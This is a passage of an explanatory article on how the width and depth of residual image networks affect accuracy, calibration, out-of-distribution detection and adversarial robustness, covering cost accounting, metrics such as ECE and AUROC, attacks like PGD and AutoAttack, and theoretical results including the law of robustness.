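# Width and depth in residual networks: effects on accuracy, calibration and robustness

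## How residual networks grow, and how their reliability is measured

A residual network, or ResNet, is a neural network in which each short group of layers adds a correction to the data it receives instead of replacing it. Four Microsoft researchers introduced the design in 2015 for image classification (assigning an image to one of a fixed set of classes), and it made networks of more than a hundred layers practical to train. The two main ways to enlarge such a network are to add layers, which makes it deeper, and to add channels, which makes it wider. Depth is the number of layers with learned weights that an input passes through in sequence. Width is the number of channels in a layer. A channel, or feature map, is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image.

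Widening or deepening a residual network usually raises its accuracy, at least up to a point. But anyone who relies on a classifier also needs to know whether its stated confidence is believable and how it handles images that are unusual or that someone has altered to cause a mistake. A width and depth that work well for accuracy may not work well for these other properties.

### The residual block

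Most layers in these networks are convolutions. A 3×3 convolution slides filters across the image and computes each output value from a 3×3 patch of all the input channels. Between convolutions, the network applies batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each channel, and ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

Adding convolutional layers to a plain network, one without residual connections, improves accuracy only up to a point. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) showed this by training plain networks on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. The 34-layer network had a validation error rate of 28.54%, against 27.94% for the 18-layer one. The deeper network also did worse on the training images, so overfitting (memorising the training images at the expense of new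 ones) could not be the cause. In principle, the deeper network could have copied the shallower one and let the additional layers pass their input along unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

The residual block makes the solution easy to find. If x_l is the input to block number l, the output is

x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l)

where F is a short stack of layers, two 3×3 convolutions in the basic version. The added x_l travels along a shortcut that skips those layers. If the best thing for a block to do is nothing, training only has to push the weights inside F towards zero. With shortcuts in place, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03%, while that of the 18-layer network barely moved (27.88%). The shortcuts in this comparison had no weights of their own, so the residual and plain networks had the same number of parameters.

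Applying the formula block after block shows that the output of the last block is the original input plus the sum of all the corrections, so an individual block can contribute very little. He and colleagues measured the size of the corrections and found that they shrink as the network gets deeper. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, considered this a weakness because nothing forces the training signal to go through a block's weights, so many blocks in a very deep network may learn almost nothing useful. They therefore tried fewer, wider blocks.

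Much of the evidence on width and depth comes from a small residual network for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour images, each 32×32 pixels, in 10 classes. CIFAR-100 has the same format and number of images, but 100 classes. The network starts with a single convolution, followed by three stages. A stage is a series of blocks that work at the same image resolution. The second and third stages each halve the resolution and double the number of channels. After the third stage, the network averages each channel over the image and feeds the averages to a final layer, which produces one score per class.

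Zagoruyko and Komodakis multiplied the channels in all three stages by a widening factor k. They introduced the notation WRN-n-k for a wide residual network with n convolutional layers. WRN-40-2 has 40 convolutional layers and twice the channels of the original thin design, for which k is 1. Networks with depths of 16, 22, 28 and 40 have 2, 3, 4 and 6 blocks in each stage, respectively.

| Stage | Resolution | Channels | Weights in one 3×3 layer | Multiply-adds in one 3×3 layer |
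|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32×32 | 16k | 2,304k² | 2.36 million × k² |
| 2 | 16×16 | 32k | 9,216k² | 2.36 million × k² |
| 3 | 8×8 | 64k | 36,864k² | 2.36 million × k² |

The last column is constant because He and colleagues doubled the channels whenever they halved the resolution, so that every layer would take the same computation. But when each stage has the same number of layers, the third stage contains about three quarters of the weights.

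The ImageNet versions differ in ways that matter when comparing results. They have four stages, and from 50 layers up they use a "bottleneck" block: a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution, and a 1×1 convolution that restores the number. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 also add blocks to ResNet-50 unevenly across the stages. To go from 50 to 101 layers, He and colleagues put all the new blocks in the third stage, which grew from 6 blocks to 23.

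### What depth and width cost

A 3×3 convolution with w input channels and w output channels has 9w² weights, because every output channel needs a separate 3×3 filter for every input channel. Applying them at each position of an r×r grid takes 9w²r² multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each). A stage of d such layers has d times as many weights and multiply-adds. Dollár, Singh and Girshick (2021), in *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling*, drop the constant 9 and write the parameters of a stage as dw² and its computation as dw²r².

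Depth appears once in these expressions and width appears twice, because widening a layer gives it more outputs and also gives the next layer more inputs. Doubling the number of blocks therefore doubles their values, while doubling k quadruples them. The published parameter counts agree, apart from rounding. Zagoruyko and Komodakis report 0.6, 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million parameters for 40-layer networks with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 8. The thin networks of He and colleagues have 0.27, 0.85 and 1.7 million parameters at 20, 56 and 110 layers.

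The rule does not fit every network called "wide". WRN-50-2 widens ResNet-50 by doubling the width of only the inner 3×3 layers of the bottleneck, so its parameters rise from 25.6 to 68.9 million, a factor of 2.7.

To compare network shapes fairly, an experimenter can quarter a network's depth and double its width, which keeps parameters and computation roughly constant but changes the running time. Dollár and colleagues also count activations, the output values of the convolutional layers. A stage of depth d, width w and resolution r has about dwr² activations, so their number grows only linearly with width.

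| Change to a stage | Parameters | Computation | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the layers | ×4 | ×4 | ×4 |
| Twice the channels | ×4 | ×4 | ×2 |
| A quarter of the layers, twice the channels | ×1 | ×1 | ×½ |

The number of activations affects running time because modern graphics processors often spend more time moving numbers in and out of memory than multiplying them. Dollár and colleagues enlarged one convolutional network in several ways and timed the results. Running time had a correlation of 0.99 with activations, 0.81 with computation and only 0.56 with parameters. They caution that timings depend on hardware and that some very large models take longer than their activations would predict. Depth also slows networks on such hardware, because layers have to run one after another while the channels within a layer can run in parallel. Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that WRN-40-4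 trains eight times faster than a thin residual network of 1,001 layers, although the two have similar parameter counts (8.9 and 10.2 million) and about the same accuracy.

This also applies beyond convolutional networks. In *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021), Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues enlarged a small vision transformer (a newer type of image network) in depth and in width, and found that which version looked better depended on the measure of efficiency. They also observe that researchers commonly match parameter counts to make comparisons fair, even when one model is much slower. Training length matters too. In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), widening gave the best trade-off between speed and accuracy after 10 passes through the training set, but deepening was clearly better after 350. A matched pair is two networks of different shape with the same parameter count, computation or training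 time, and its results mean little unless the reader knows which of these was matched.

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let every patch draw on every other, now outperform residual networks on many benchmarks, as *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) acknowledges. Researchers still study residual networks partly out of habit. ResNet-50 remains a standard representative of convolutional networks, and *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark on gastrointestinal images, uses it in that role for comparison with a transformer. However, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) considers dependence on ResNet and other old designs a limitation of most large benchmarks for methods that explain a network's decisions.

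The better reason is that transformers also consist of residual blocks and face the same trade-off. In *Step by Step Network*, Han, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate that a residual model with D blocks of width C needs computation on the order of C²D, whatever the blocks contain. If total computation is fixed, going from two blocks to three means narrowing the network by a factor of about √(3/2), or 1.22. This calculation applies to current designs, but experiments would have to show whether findings about calibration or robustness also apply.

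### Confidence and calibration

The simplest measure of a classifier is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly. The error rate is the share it misclassifies.

A network's final layer gives each class a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the networks of the time were mostly poorly calibrated, and usually overconfident.

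Their main yardstick was expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into M bins by confidence (Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width), takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here n is the number of predictions, |B_m| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.95 in one bin and 40 with confidence 0.70 in another. In the first bin, 51 predictions are correct, so the accuracy is 0.85 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. In the second, 28 are correct, so the accuracy is 0.70 and there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

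A second network that makes the same 100 predictions, but with a confidence of 0.85 on the first 60, would also be right 79 times out of 100 but would have an ECE of zero. Real networks with similar error rates can also differ in ECE. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues report an error of 27.83% and an ECE of 16.53% for a 110-layer residual network, and an error of 26.45% and an ECE of 10.37% for a DenseNet, a different convolutional design. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had a much higher error of 44.92% but a lower ECE of 4.85%.

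A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. One that ignores the image and always answers "cat" with 10% confidence has an ECE of zero on CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the test images are cats. Estimates of ECE from a limited number of predictions are also biased, which matters when comparing published models. Researchers therefore often report negative log-likelihood (NLL) as well, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true class, averaged over the test inputs. A probability of 0.9 for the true class contributes about 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 contributes about 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the total. Expected NLL reaches its minimum only when the network's probabilities are the true ones, so a classifier cannot minimize it by ignoring the image and always answering "cat". However, NLL depends on both accuracy and calibration,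 so a lower value does not show which of them improved.

Temperature scaling can remove much of a network's overconfidence with little computation. It divides all the logits of a trained network by a single number T before the softmax, with T chosen to minimise NLL on held-out data. For example, a three-class network with logits of 4, 2 and 0 has a confidence of 0.87. Setting T to 2 changes the logits to 2, 1 and 0 and lowers the confidence to 0.67. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the classes doesn't change. For the 110-layer network above, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% and NLL from 1.50 to 1.04, while the error stayed at 27.83%.

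Temperature scaling complicates comparisons between networks of different widths and depths. If a wide network has a worse ECE than a deep one before scaling but the same ECE afterwards, the difference is real but matters only to people who don't apply temperature scaling, which takes a fraction of a second. A difference that remains after scaling is more serious.

### Inputs unlike the training data

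All of the measures so far are meant for test images that resemble the training images. For temperature scaling, Guo and colleagues similarly assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. A temperature that suits clean photographs may not suit blurred ones.

A distribution shift is a difference between training and test inputs that leaves the set of classes unchanged, as when the test images are blurred. The usual test for ImageNet classifiers is ImageNet-C, for which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. Because the corrupted images keep their original labels, one can still compute accuracy, ECE and NLL, and measure how fast each gets worse as the corruption increases.

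Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the training classes, such as a photograph of a house number given to a network trained only on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Any class the network predicts for such an image will be wrong. A simple detector flags inputs on which the network's confidence is low.

The standard measure of a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If two familiar images get confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones get 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, halving every confidence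 would leave it unchanged but make a well-calibrated network badly calibrated. A network can therefore have a good AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse.

### Adversarial robustness

The last group of tests uses adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the classifier gets them wrong. The most common limit for images is an ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") limit, which caps the change to each pixel value but not the number of values that change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each red, green or blue value change by up to 8, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

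Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under a stated attack and a stated limit on the perturbation's size. Images that the network gets wrong without any attack count as failures, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Perturbation stability measures only whether the predicted class stays the same, whether or not it is correct. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

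Projected gradient descent (PGD) was the usual attack for some years. It computes how the loss, normally the NLL of the true class, changes with each pixel value, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the image back inside the limit if the step took it outside, and repeats. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to two causes, one of which is the fixed step size, which may suit one network and not another.

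The second cause is extreme confidence, which links robustness to calibration. When a network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence for which the gradient was zero at almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant let the attack succeed, even though it changes none of the network's decisions. If one shape of network tends to be more confident than another, it could therefore look more robust under plain PGD for that reason alone.

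Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of them uses a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, is a different gradient-based attack. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network, up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

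AutoAttack was proposed as a minimum test, and researchers have largely adopted it as one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark and relies on it. Several studies of width and depth predate AutoAttack or used only PGD, so their robust accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

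## What theory predicts about width and depth

Theoretical work on width and depth mostly studies simplified networks, which are often fully connected (every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous layer) and usually lack batch normalisation. Many results apply only before training has changed the weights much. For the residual networks used in practice, these results are hypotheses, and some of them conflict.

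### A network as a sum of paths

Writing out two residual blocks at once shows something that the formula for a single block hides. Take a network with blocks F₁ and F₂ and input x. The first block outputs x + F₁(x). The second adds its own correction to that, so the final output is

x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x))

If F₂ were linear, the last term would split in two and the output would be

x + F₁(x) + F₂(x) + F₂(F₁(x))

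Each of the four terms corresponds to a path through the network. The input can skip both blocks or go through only the first, only the second, or both. A third block would double the number of paths to eight, and L blocks give 2^L paths.

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) treats a residual network as a collection of paths whose outputs are summed, much as an ensemble combines the outputs of several models, usually by averaging. Real residual blocks contain ReLUs, so they aren't linear and the paths don't separate exactly. The question is whether trained networks behave roughly as if they did.

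Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, then deleted blocks while leaving the shortcuts in place. Deleting one block removes half of the paths, yet the error hardly changed unless the block was one that halves the resolution. In a 15-layer VGG network, a plain convolutional design, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting 10 blocks from the residual network leaves only about one path in a thousand, and it raised the error from about 6% to around 20%. Deleting 20 blocks did severe damage. Shuffling the order of the blocks also raised the error gradually. An ensemble's error likewise rises gradually as it loses members.

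More than 95% of the paths in this network go through 19 to 35 blocks, but these long paths contribute little to training. Veit and colleagues sampled individual paths in the trained network and measured the gradient that reached the input along each one. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with path length. After allowing for the number of paths of each length, they found that nearly all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

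They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which centres the path lengths on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the ordinary network, and the difference was not statistically significant. So training doesn't seem to need the long paths. The result doesn't show that a 23-block network would do equally well, because different batches trained different blocks.

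*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) contains a more direct test of whether width can replace depth. Each block in this design adds several corrections to the same input, side by side, which is a form of widening. On CIFAR-10, a 14-layer version with six blocks of 10 corrections had an error of 6.42%, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two versions of the 110-layer residual network, all with 1.7 million parameters. An 8-layer version with three blocks of 23 corrections did worse, at 7.37%. It has 69 corrections in total, more than the 54 in each 110-layer network, but an input can go through at most three of them in sequence. In these small networks on one dataset, widening replaced depth when there were six blocks in sequence, but not when there were three.

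The balance between paths can also change during training. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) attributes the change mainly to a scale factor that batch normalisation learns for each channel. The gradient measurements above come from a trained network, so they may not hold early in training.

### Depth as the size of an ensemble

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, replaced the analogy with a formula. They multiply every correction by a number λ, which is 1 in an ordinary residual network. For two blocks, the last term of the output becomes λF₂(x + λF₁(x)). If λ is small, the input to F₂ differs only slightly from x, so a linear approximation of F₂ around x is good enough:

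F₂(x + λF₁(x)) ≈ F₂(x) + λF₂′(x)F₁(x)

Here F₂′(x) is the matrix of derivatives of F₂ at x. The output is then

x + λF₁(x) + λF₂(x) + λ²F₂′(x)F₁(x) + smaller terms

The fourth term now has an exact meaning. It is the linear approximation of F₂ applied to the output of F₁, and not F₂ itself applied to that output. For L blocks, the same steps give

x + λ Σ_i F_i(x) + λ² Σ_{i<j} F_j′(x)F_i(x) + …

The first sum has L terms, each a small network with one block, and the second has L(L−1)/2 terms, each involving two blocks. Dherin and Munn conclude that depth sets the number of models in the ensemble and width sets the capacity of each. On this account, adding a block to a wide residual network adds a model to the ensemble, and increasing the widening factor increases every model's capacity.

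Dherin and Munn call greater depth "mathematically equivalent" to a larger ensemble, which is too strong a description of real networks. The terms shrink from one order to the next only if λ is small enough, and with λ = 1 the later terms can dominate. The derivation also needs derivatives that ReLU does not have at zero. Averaging many models helps mainly when they make different mistakes, which is not guaranteed here because the members of the ensemble train together on a single loss.

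The formula explains why very deep networks are hard to train without normalisation. The number of terms of order k grows roughly as L^k/k!, so the output can become enormous. Setting λ to 1/L turns the sums into something like averages. Dherin and Munn tested this choice and the larger value 1/√L on CIFAR-10, using blocks of two convolutions with no change of resolution between blocks. The table gives test accuracy.

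| Scaling of each correction | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, with batch normalisation | 90.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| λ = 1, no normalisation | 85.2% | failed | failed |
| λ = 1/L, no normalisation | 87.9% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| λ = 1/√L, no normalisation | 88.0% | 89.0% | 86.8% |

Scaling made the deep networks trainable, as the formula predicts, but enlarging the ensemble did not reliably improve accuracy. Going from 10 to 100 blocks lowered the normalised network's accuracy by a point and raised that of the network with λ = 1/√L by a point. The last column reflects changes in both depth and width, because memory limits forced Dherin and Munn to halve the width of the 1,000-block networks. They also used no weight decay and kept the learning rate constant, which probably lowered all the figures. Still, the results are consistent with Zagoruyko and Komodakis's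 earlier suspicion that extra blocks in a very deep network learn little, which they called diminishing feature reuse.

### Networks that are both very wide and very deep

Separate theoretical work also leads to 1/√L. Before training, the weights are random, so every block adds a random correction. In a simple residual network with one ReLU layer per block and no scaling, each block multiplies the average squared size of the signal by 1.5. After 50 blocks, that average is more than 600 million times its starting value.

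If every correction is 1/√L times its original size, the factor per block falls to 1 + 1/(2L), and the growth over the whole network is

(1 + 1/(2L))^L

This is 1.61 for 5 blocks and 1.644 for 50, and it never exceeds about 1.65. With any weaker scaling, the signal grows without bound as depth increases. With stronger scaling, such as 1/L, the random corrections fade away in a very deep network, so before training the network does little more than pass on its input.

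The square root appears because random corrections partly cancel. The sum of L unrelated corrections grows as √L, whereas the sum of L corrections that all point the same way grows as L. Dherin and Munn argue for 1/L by counting terms without allowing for cancellation, which may be part of why 1/√L worked better in their experiments. They themselves suggest that 1/L suppresses the higher-order terms too much.

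Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, used this scaling to study what happens when width and depth both go to infinity. They looked at the covariance of two inputs, which is the average product of the values that the two inputs produce in the same layer. It measures how similar the inputs look to the network at that point. One could make the network infinitely wide first and then infinitely deep, or the other way round, or increase both together. The limits commute if every route leads to the same covariance. Hayou and Yang proved that they do, and that for a network of width m the typical error is at most

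C × (1/√m + 1/√L)

where C depends on the inputs but not on the network's size.

Plain networks behave differently from residual networks. In Hayou and Yang's simulations, a plain network with 500 layers produced values close to a normal distribution when its width was 10,000, but produced extreme values much more often when its width was 500. Plain networks also make any two inputs look nearly identical as depth grows, which makes them hard to train.

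For residual networks with this scaling, the width and depth limits commute, so the ratio of width to depth stops mattering once both are large. Width seems to matter more for reaching that point, because the growth factors above are nearly the same for 5 blocks as for infinitely many. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, 2023) extends the result to other scalings and finds that the covariance error shrinks like 1/√m with width m and 1/L with depth L.

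All of this concerns untrained networks. Training makes the analysis harder because each update to a layer depends on all the other layers, so the weights stop being independent. Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, proved that the limits still commute after any fixed number of training steps. Their assumptions are restrictive:

- The network is linear, with no ReLU or other activation function.
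- The main proof uses one training example and the squared error, although they say it extends to a finite training set.
- Only the weights inside the blocks change.
- Gradient clipping limits the size of each update.

Without clipping, the output of a typical network still converges, but the average squared output over initial weights becomes infinite as depth grows, even after a single training step and at any fixed width. This happens because rare sets of initial weights give outputs so large that they dominate the average. The error bound also has a constant that depends on the number of training steps, so the theorem does not describe training whose length increases with network size.

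Zhang and Hayou's experiments include cases that the proof does not cover. They trained networks of five different shapes, from twice as deep as wide to 20 times as wide as deep, on a small synthetic regression task and on HIGGS, a physics dataset with two classes. Small networks of different shapes gave different outputs, but the outputs converged as the networks grew. On the regression task, the outputs also converged with ReLU and four other activation functions. The error fell roughly as 1/√m with width m and, after the first few steps, roughly as 1/L with depth L.

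At these rates, halving the error from finite width takes four times the channels and so about 16 times the parameters, while halving the error from finite depth takes only twice the blocks and twice the parameters. In practice, the depth error soon became too small to notice next to the width error. But an output close to the limit isn't necessarily more accurate. Most experiments on shape also use networks far from the limit, with as few as 16 channels in the first stage and a handful of blocks per stage, and with batch normalisation instead of 1/√L scaling, so shape could still matter a good deal at these sizes without contradicting the theorems.

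### Average sensitivity to small changes

The results so far describe signals inside the network. Robustness depends on how much the output changes when the input does. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied this for fully connected ReLU networks. They take an input x, pick a random point x̂ within distance ε of it, and estimate the change in the output from the network's slope at x:

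average of ‖∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x̂)‖

Zhu and colleagues' measure is an average over inputs, random points and, in their main theorem, random initial weights. They call it "perturbation stability", but a larger value means a less stable network. "Average sensitivity" is a better name, because "perturbation stability" already has another meaning in robustness tests.

Average sensitivity is quite different from adversarial robustness because it measures the response to random perturbations, and in a high-dimensional space a random direction is almost never one that changes the output much. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 input values, a random step changes a single output on average by only about one seventieth as much as a step of the same size in the steepest direction. Rescaling the logits also changes average sensitivity without affecting accuracy.

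The main theorem covers "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their initial values. For a network with L layers of width m, d input values and o outputs, the bounds are as follows, up to an unknown constant.

| Initialisation | Variance of the weights in hidden layers | Upper bound on average sensitivity, divided by ε |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/m | (√(L³m/d) × e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d)) × 0.707^(L−2) |
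| He | 2/m | √(L³m/d) × e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d) |
| Neural tangent kernel (NTK) | 2/m | √(L³m/o) × e^(−m/L³) + 1 |

Width, m, appears in both a square root, which grows with m, and an exponential, which shrinks. With L = 10 layers, the product √(L³m) × e^(−m/L³) is about 286 at a width of 100, 429 at 500, 191 at 2,000 and 0.14 at 10,000. Widening the network therefore raises the bound until m = L³/2 and lowers it after that. Once the network is wide enough, the first term vanishes and the bound no longer depends on width. Two earlier bounds that Zhu and colleagues cite grew with the square root of width indefinitely, which made wide networks look much worse.

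The effect of depth depends on the initialisation. Under He initialisation, a common choice for ReLU networks, the bound rises with depth roughly as L^1.5 until the network is extremely wide. Under LeCun initialisation, the bound falls exponentially with depth, by a factor of 0.707^(L−2). This isn't much of an advantage, because the output becomes less sensitive to the input partly by shrinking. ReLU halves the signal's energy in every layer, and LeCun initialisation doesn't compensate. Zhu and colleagues point out that deep networks with this initialisation are hard to train.

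Another theorem covers training in which the weights move far from their initial values, and in that setting greater width lowers the bound. But it applies only to the early training of two-layer networks whose width is much larger than the square of the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that means a width well above 2.5 billion.

It is also unclear how well lazy training describes real networks. Zhu and colleagues classify the common initialisations as lazy. However, Hayou and Yang observe that kernel methods based on the lazy limit perform significantly worse than well-tuned networks of finite width, so the movement of the weights during training must matter for performance.

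The experiments support the direction of the bounds. Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST handwritten digits, with widths from 16 to 16,384 and depths from 2 to 10. As width increased, average sensitivity rose and then fell. It increased with depth under He initialisation and decreased with depth under LeCun initialisation. In a much smaller check on residual networks, they compared ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 at several widths. The deeper network was more sensitive, but they called the rise and fall with width "insignificant".

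Two depths provide little evidence, and the theorem can't make up for that because it does not cover shortcuts and width has no obvious equivalent in a convolutional network. For 28 layers, the bound peaks at a width of about 11,000. The last stage of WRN-28-10 has 640 channels, which contain 40,960 values in total. Widening this network would therefore make the bound worse if width means the number of channels, but better if it means the total number of values.

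### The law of robustness

Another theorem concerns the worst case and applies directly to residual networks. A network's Lipschitz constant is the greatest rate at which its output can change anywhere in the input space, so a small constant guarantees that small perturbations have small effects. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network with too few parameters cannot both fit noisy training data and have a small Lipschitz constant.

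Suppose there are n training examples with d input values each, and the network has p parameters. The labels are partly random, with noise variance σ², and the network's average squared error on the training set is below σ² by at least ε. This means that it has fitted some of the noise. Then, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

(ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

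Fitting n examples normally takes about n parameters. According to this law, fitting them smoothly takes about nd, which is d times as many.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant K. The theorem assumes the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, which implies that a function with limited slope takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. If the labels are randomly +1 or −1, such a function will rarely match both kinds. The chance that it fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/K²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/K²), which is tiny unless K² is at least about nd/p.

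For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. √(nd/p) is then about 2.1 for WRN-28-10, which has 36.5 million parameters, and about 0.76 for WRN-70-16, which has about 267 million. The law does not support concluding from these values that WRN-28-10 is too small to be robust or that WRN-70-16 is large enough.

One reason is that the constants are unknown or very unfavourable. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the law with an explicit condition, nε² ≥ 4,096 × log(16/δ), where n is the number of examples and δ is the chance that the conclusion fails. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε must be at least 0.69. Since ε cannot exceed the noise variance σ², and a label that is +1 or −1 at random has a variance of 1, the theorem applies only if the labels are mostly noise, whereas CIFAR-10 labels are mostly correct. The condition in Bubeck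 and Sellke's own theorem is stricter, and no allowed value of ε meets it for 50,000 examples at that δ. Even if the law holds outside the proven range, the factor ε/σ cannot exceed σ, so it is small when there is little noise.

The right value of d is also uncertain. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and Bubeck and Sellke expect the law to depend on a lower "effective dimension". If that were 100 for CIFAR-10, the figure for WRN-28-10 would fall from 2.1 to 0.37. They tested the idea on MNIST, where published experiments showed robust accuracy jumping from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reaching about 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than any robustly trained network had at the time. They call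 this discussion "highly speculative".

The law is also only a lower limit. Enough parameters make a smooth fit possible, but training may not find it. The law does not apply if the network doesn't fit the noise, for example because training stopped early.

The law predicts very little about the effects of width and depth. It depends mainly on the number of parameters, with shared weights, as in a convolution, counted once. Depth enters through the estimate of how many different functions a network can represent. A small change to one weight can grow in every later layer, so the estimate increases with depth, and the limit becomes √(nd/(Lp)). The apparent benefit of depth in this formula comes mostly from a loose estimate. A network with four times the layers and half the width has about the same number of parameters but a limit half as high. Bubeck and Sellke show that this advantage almost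 disappears if the product of the layers' norms (the most that each layer can stretch its input) stays moderate. Many training methods are already designed to keep it moderate.

Later papers make the law of robustness more general, but they do not show how to choose a network's width and depth. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition on the inputs. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open, where the weights can be arbitrarily large. *Four Extensions* covers networks with several outputs, which classifiers need.

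### Predictions that experiments can test

If residual networks rely mainly on short paths, as the path view holds, then replacing blocks with extra channels at the same parameter count should reduce accuracy only slightly until few blocks remain in sequence. A steady drop in accuracy, starting with the first blocks removed, would be evidence against this view. Under the theory of commuting limits, differences between network shapes should also shrink as width and depth both grow, at least with 1/√L scaling.

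The bounds of Zhu and colleagues suggest that, in a network with He initialisation, adding layers at a fixed width increases sensitivity, while adding enough channels eventually reduces it. A fair test of this must correct for the size of the logits. The bounds do not settle whether adversarial training, which explicitly penalises sensitivity, changes the pattern.

The law of robustness suggests that robust accuracy should keep improving with the number of parameters for longer than clean accuracy does. It gives no strong reason to expect a difference between two shapes with the same number of parameters. A consistent difference in experiments would probably come from how the networks train or from something else the law leaves out. It would not refute the law, which sets a lower limit that two networks can both satisfy while still differing greatly.

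None of these results predicts calibration, because they describe the size of signals, the slope of the output and the training error, and a network's ECE does not follow from any of these.

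## Controlled experiments on accuracy

A controlled experiment on network shape trains several networks on the same data with the same procedure and varies only their depth or width. If their accuracies differ by more than those of repeated runs of one network, the shape is the cause, at least under that procedure. In most of these experiments on CIFAR, wide networks of moderate depth are more accurate than thin, very deep ones. On ImageNet, depth does better, and the best shape can change with the length of training.

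### Trading layers for channels on CIFAR

Zagoruyko and Komodakis took the idea of diminishing feature reuse, that many blocks in a very deep network learn little, from earlier work on networks with gated shortcuts. They saw the success of stochastic depth, which randomly disables blocks during training, as proof of this idea. In the results they cite, stochastic depth cut the CIFAR-10 error of a 1,202-layer network from 7.93% to 4.91%, and that of a 110-layer network from 6.43% to 5.23%. But randomly disabling blocks also discourages overfitting, which could also explain the improvement.

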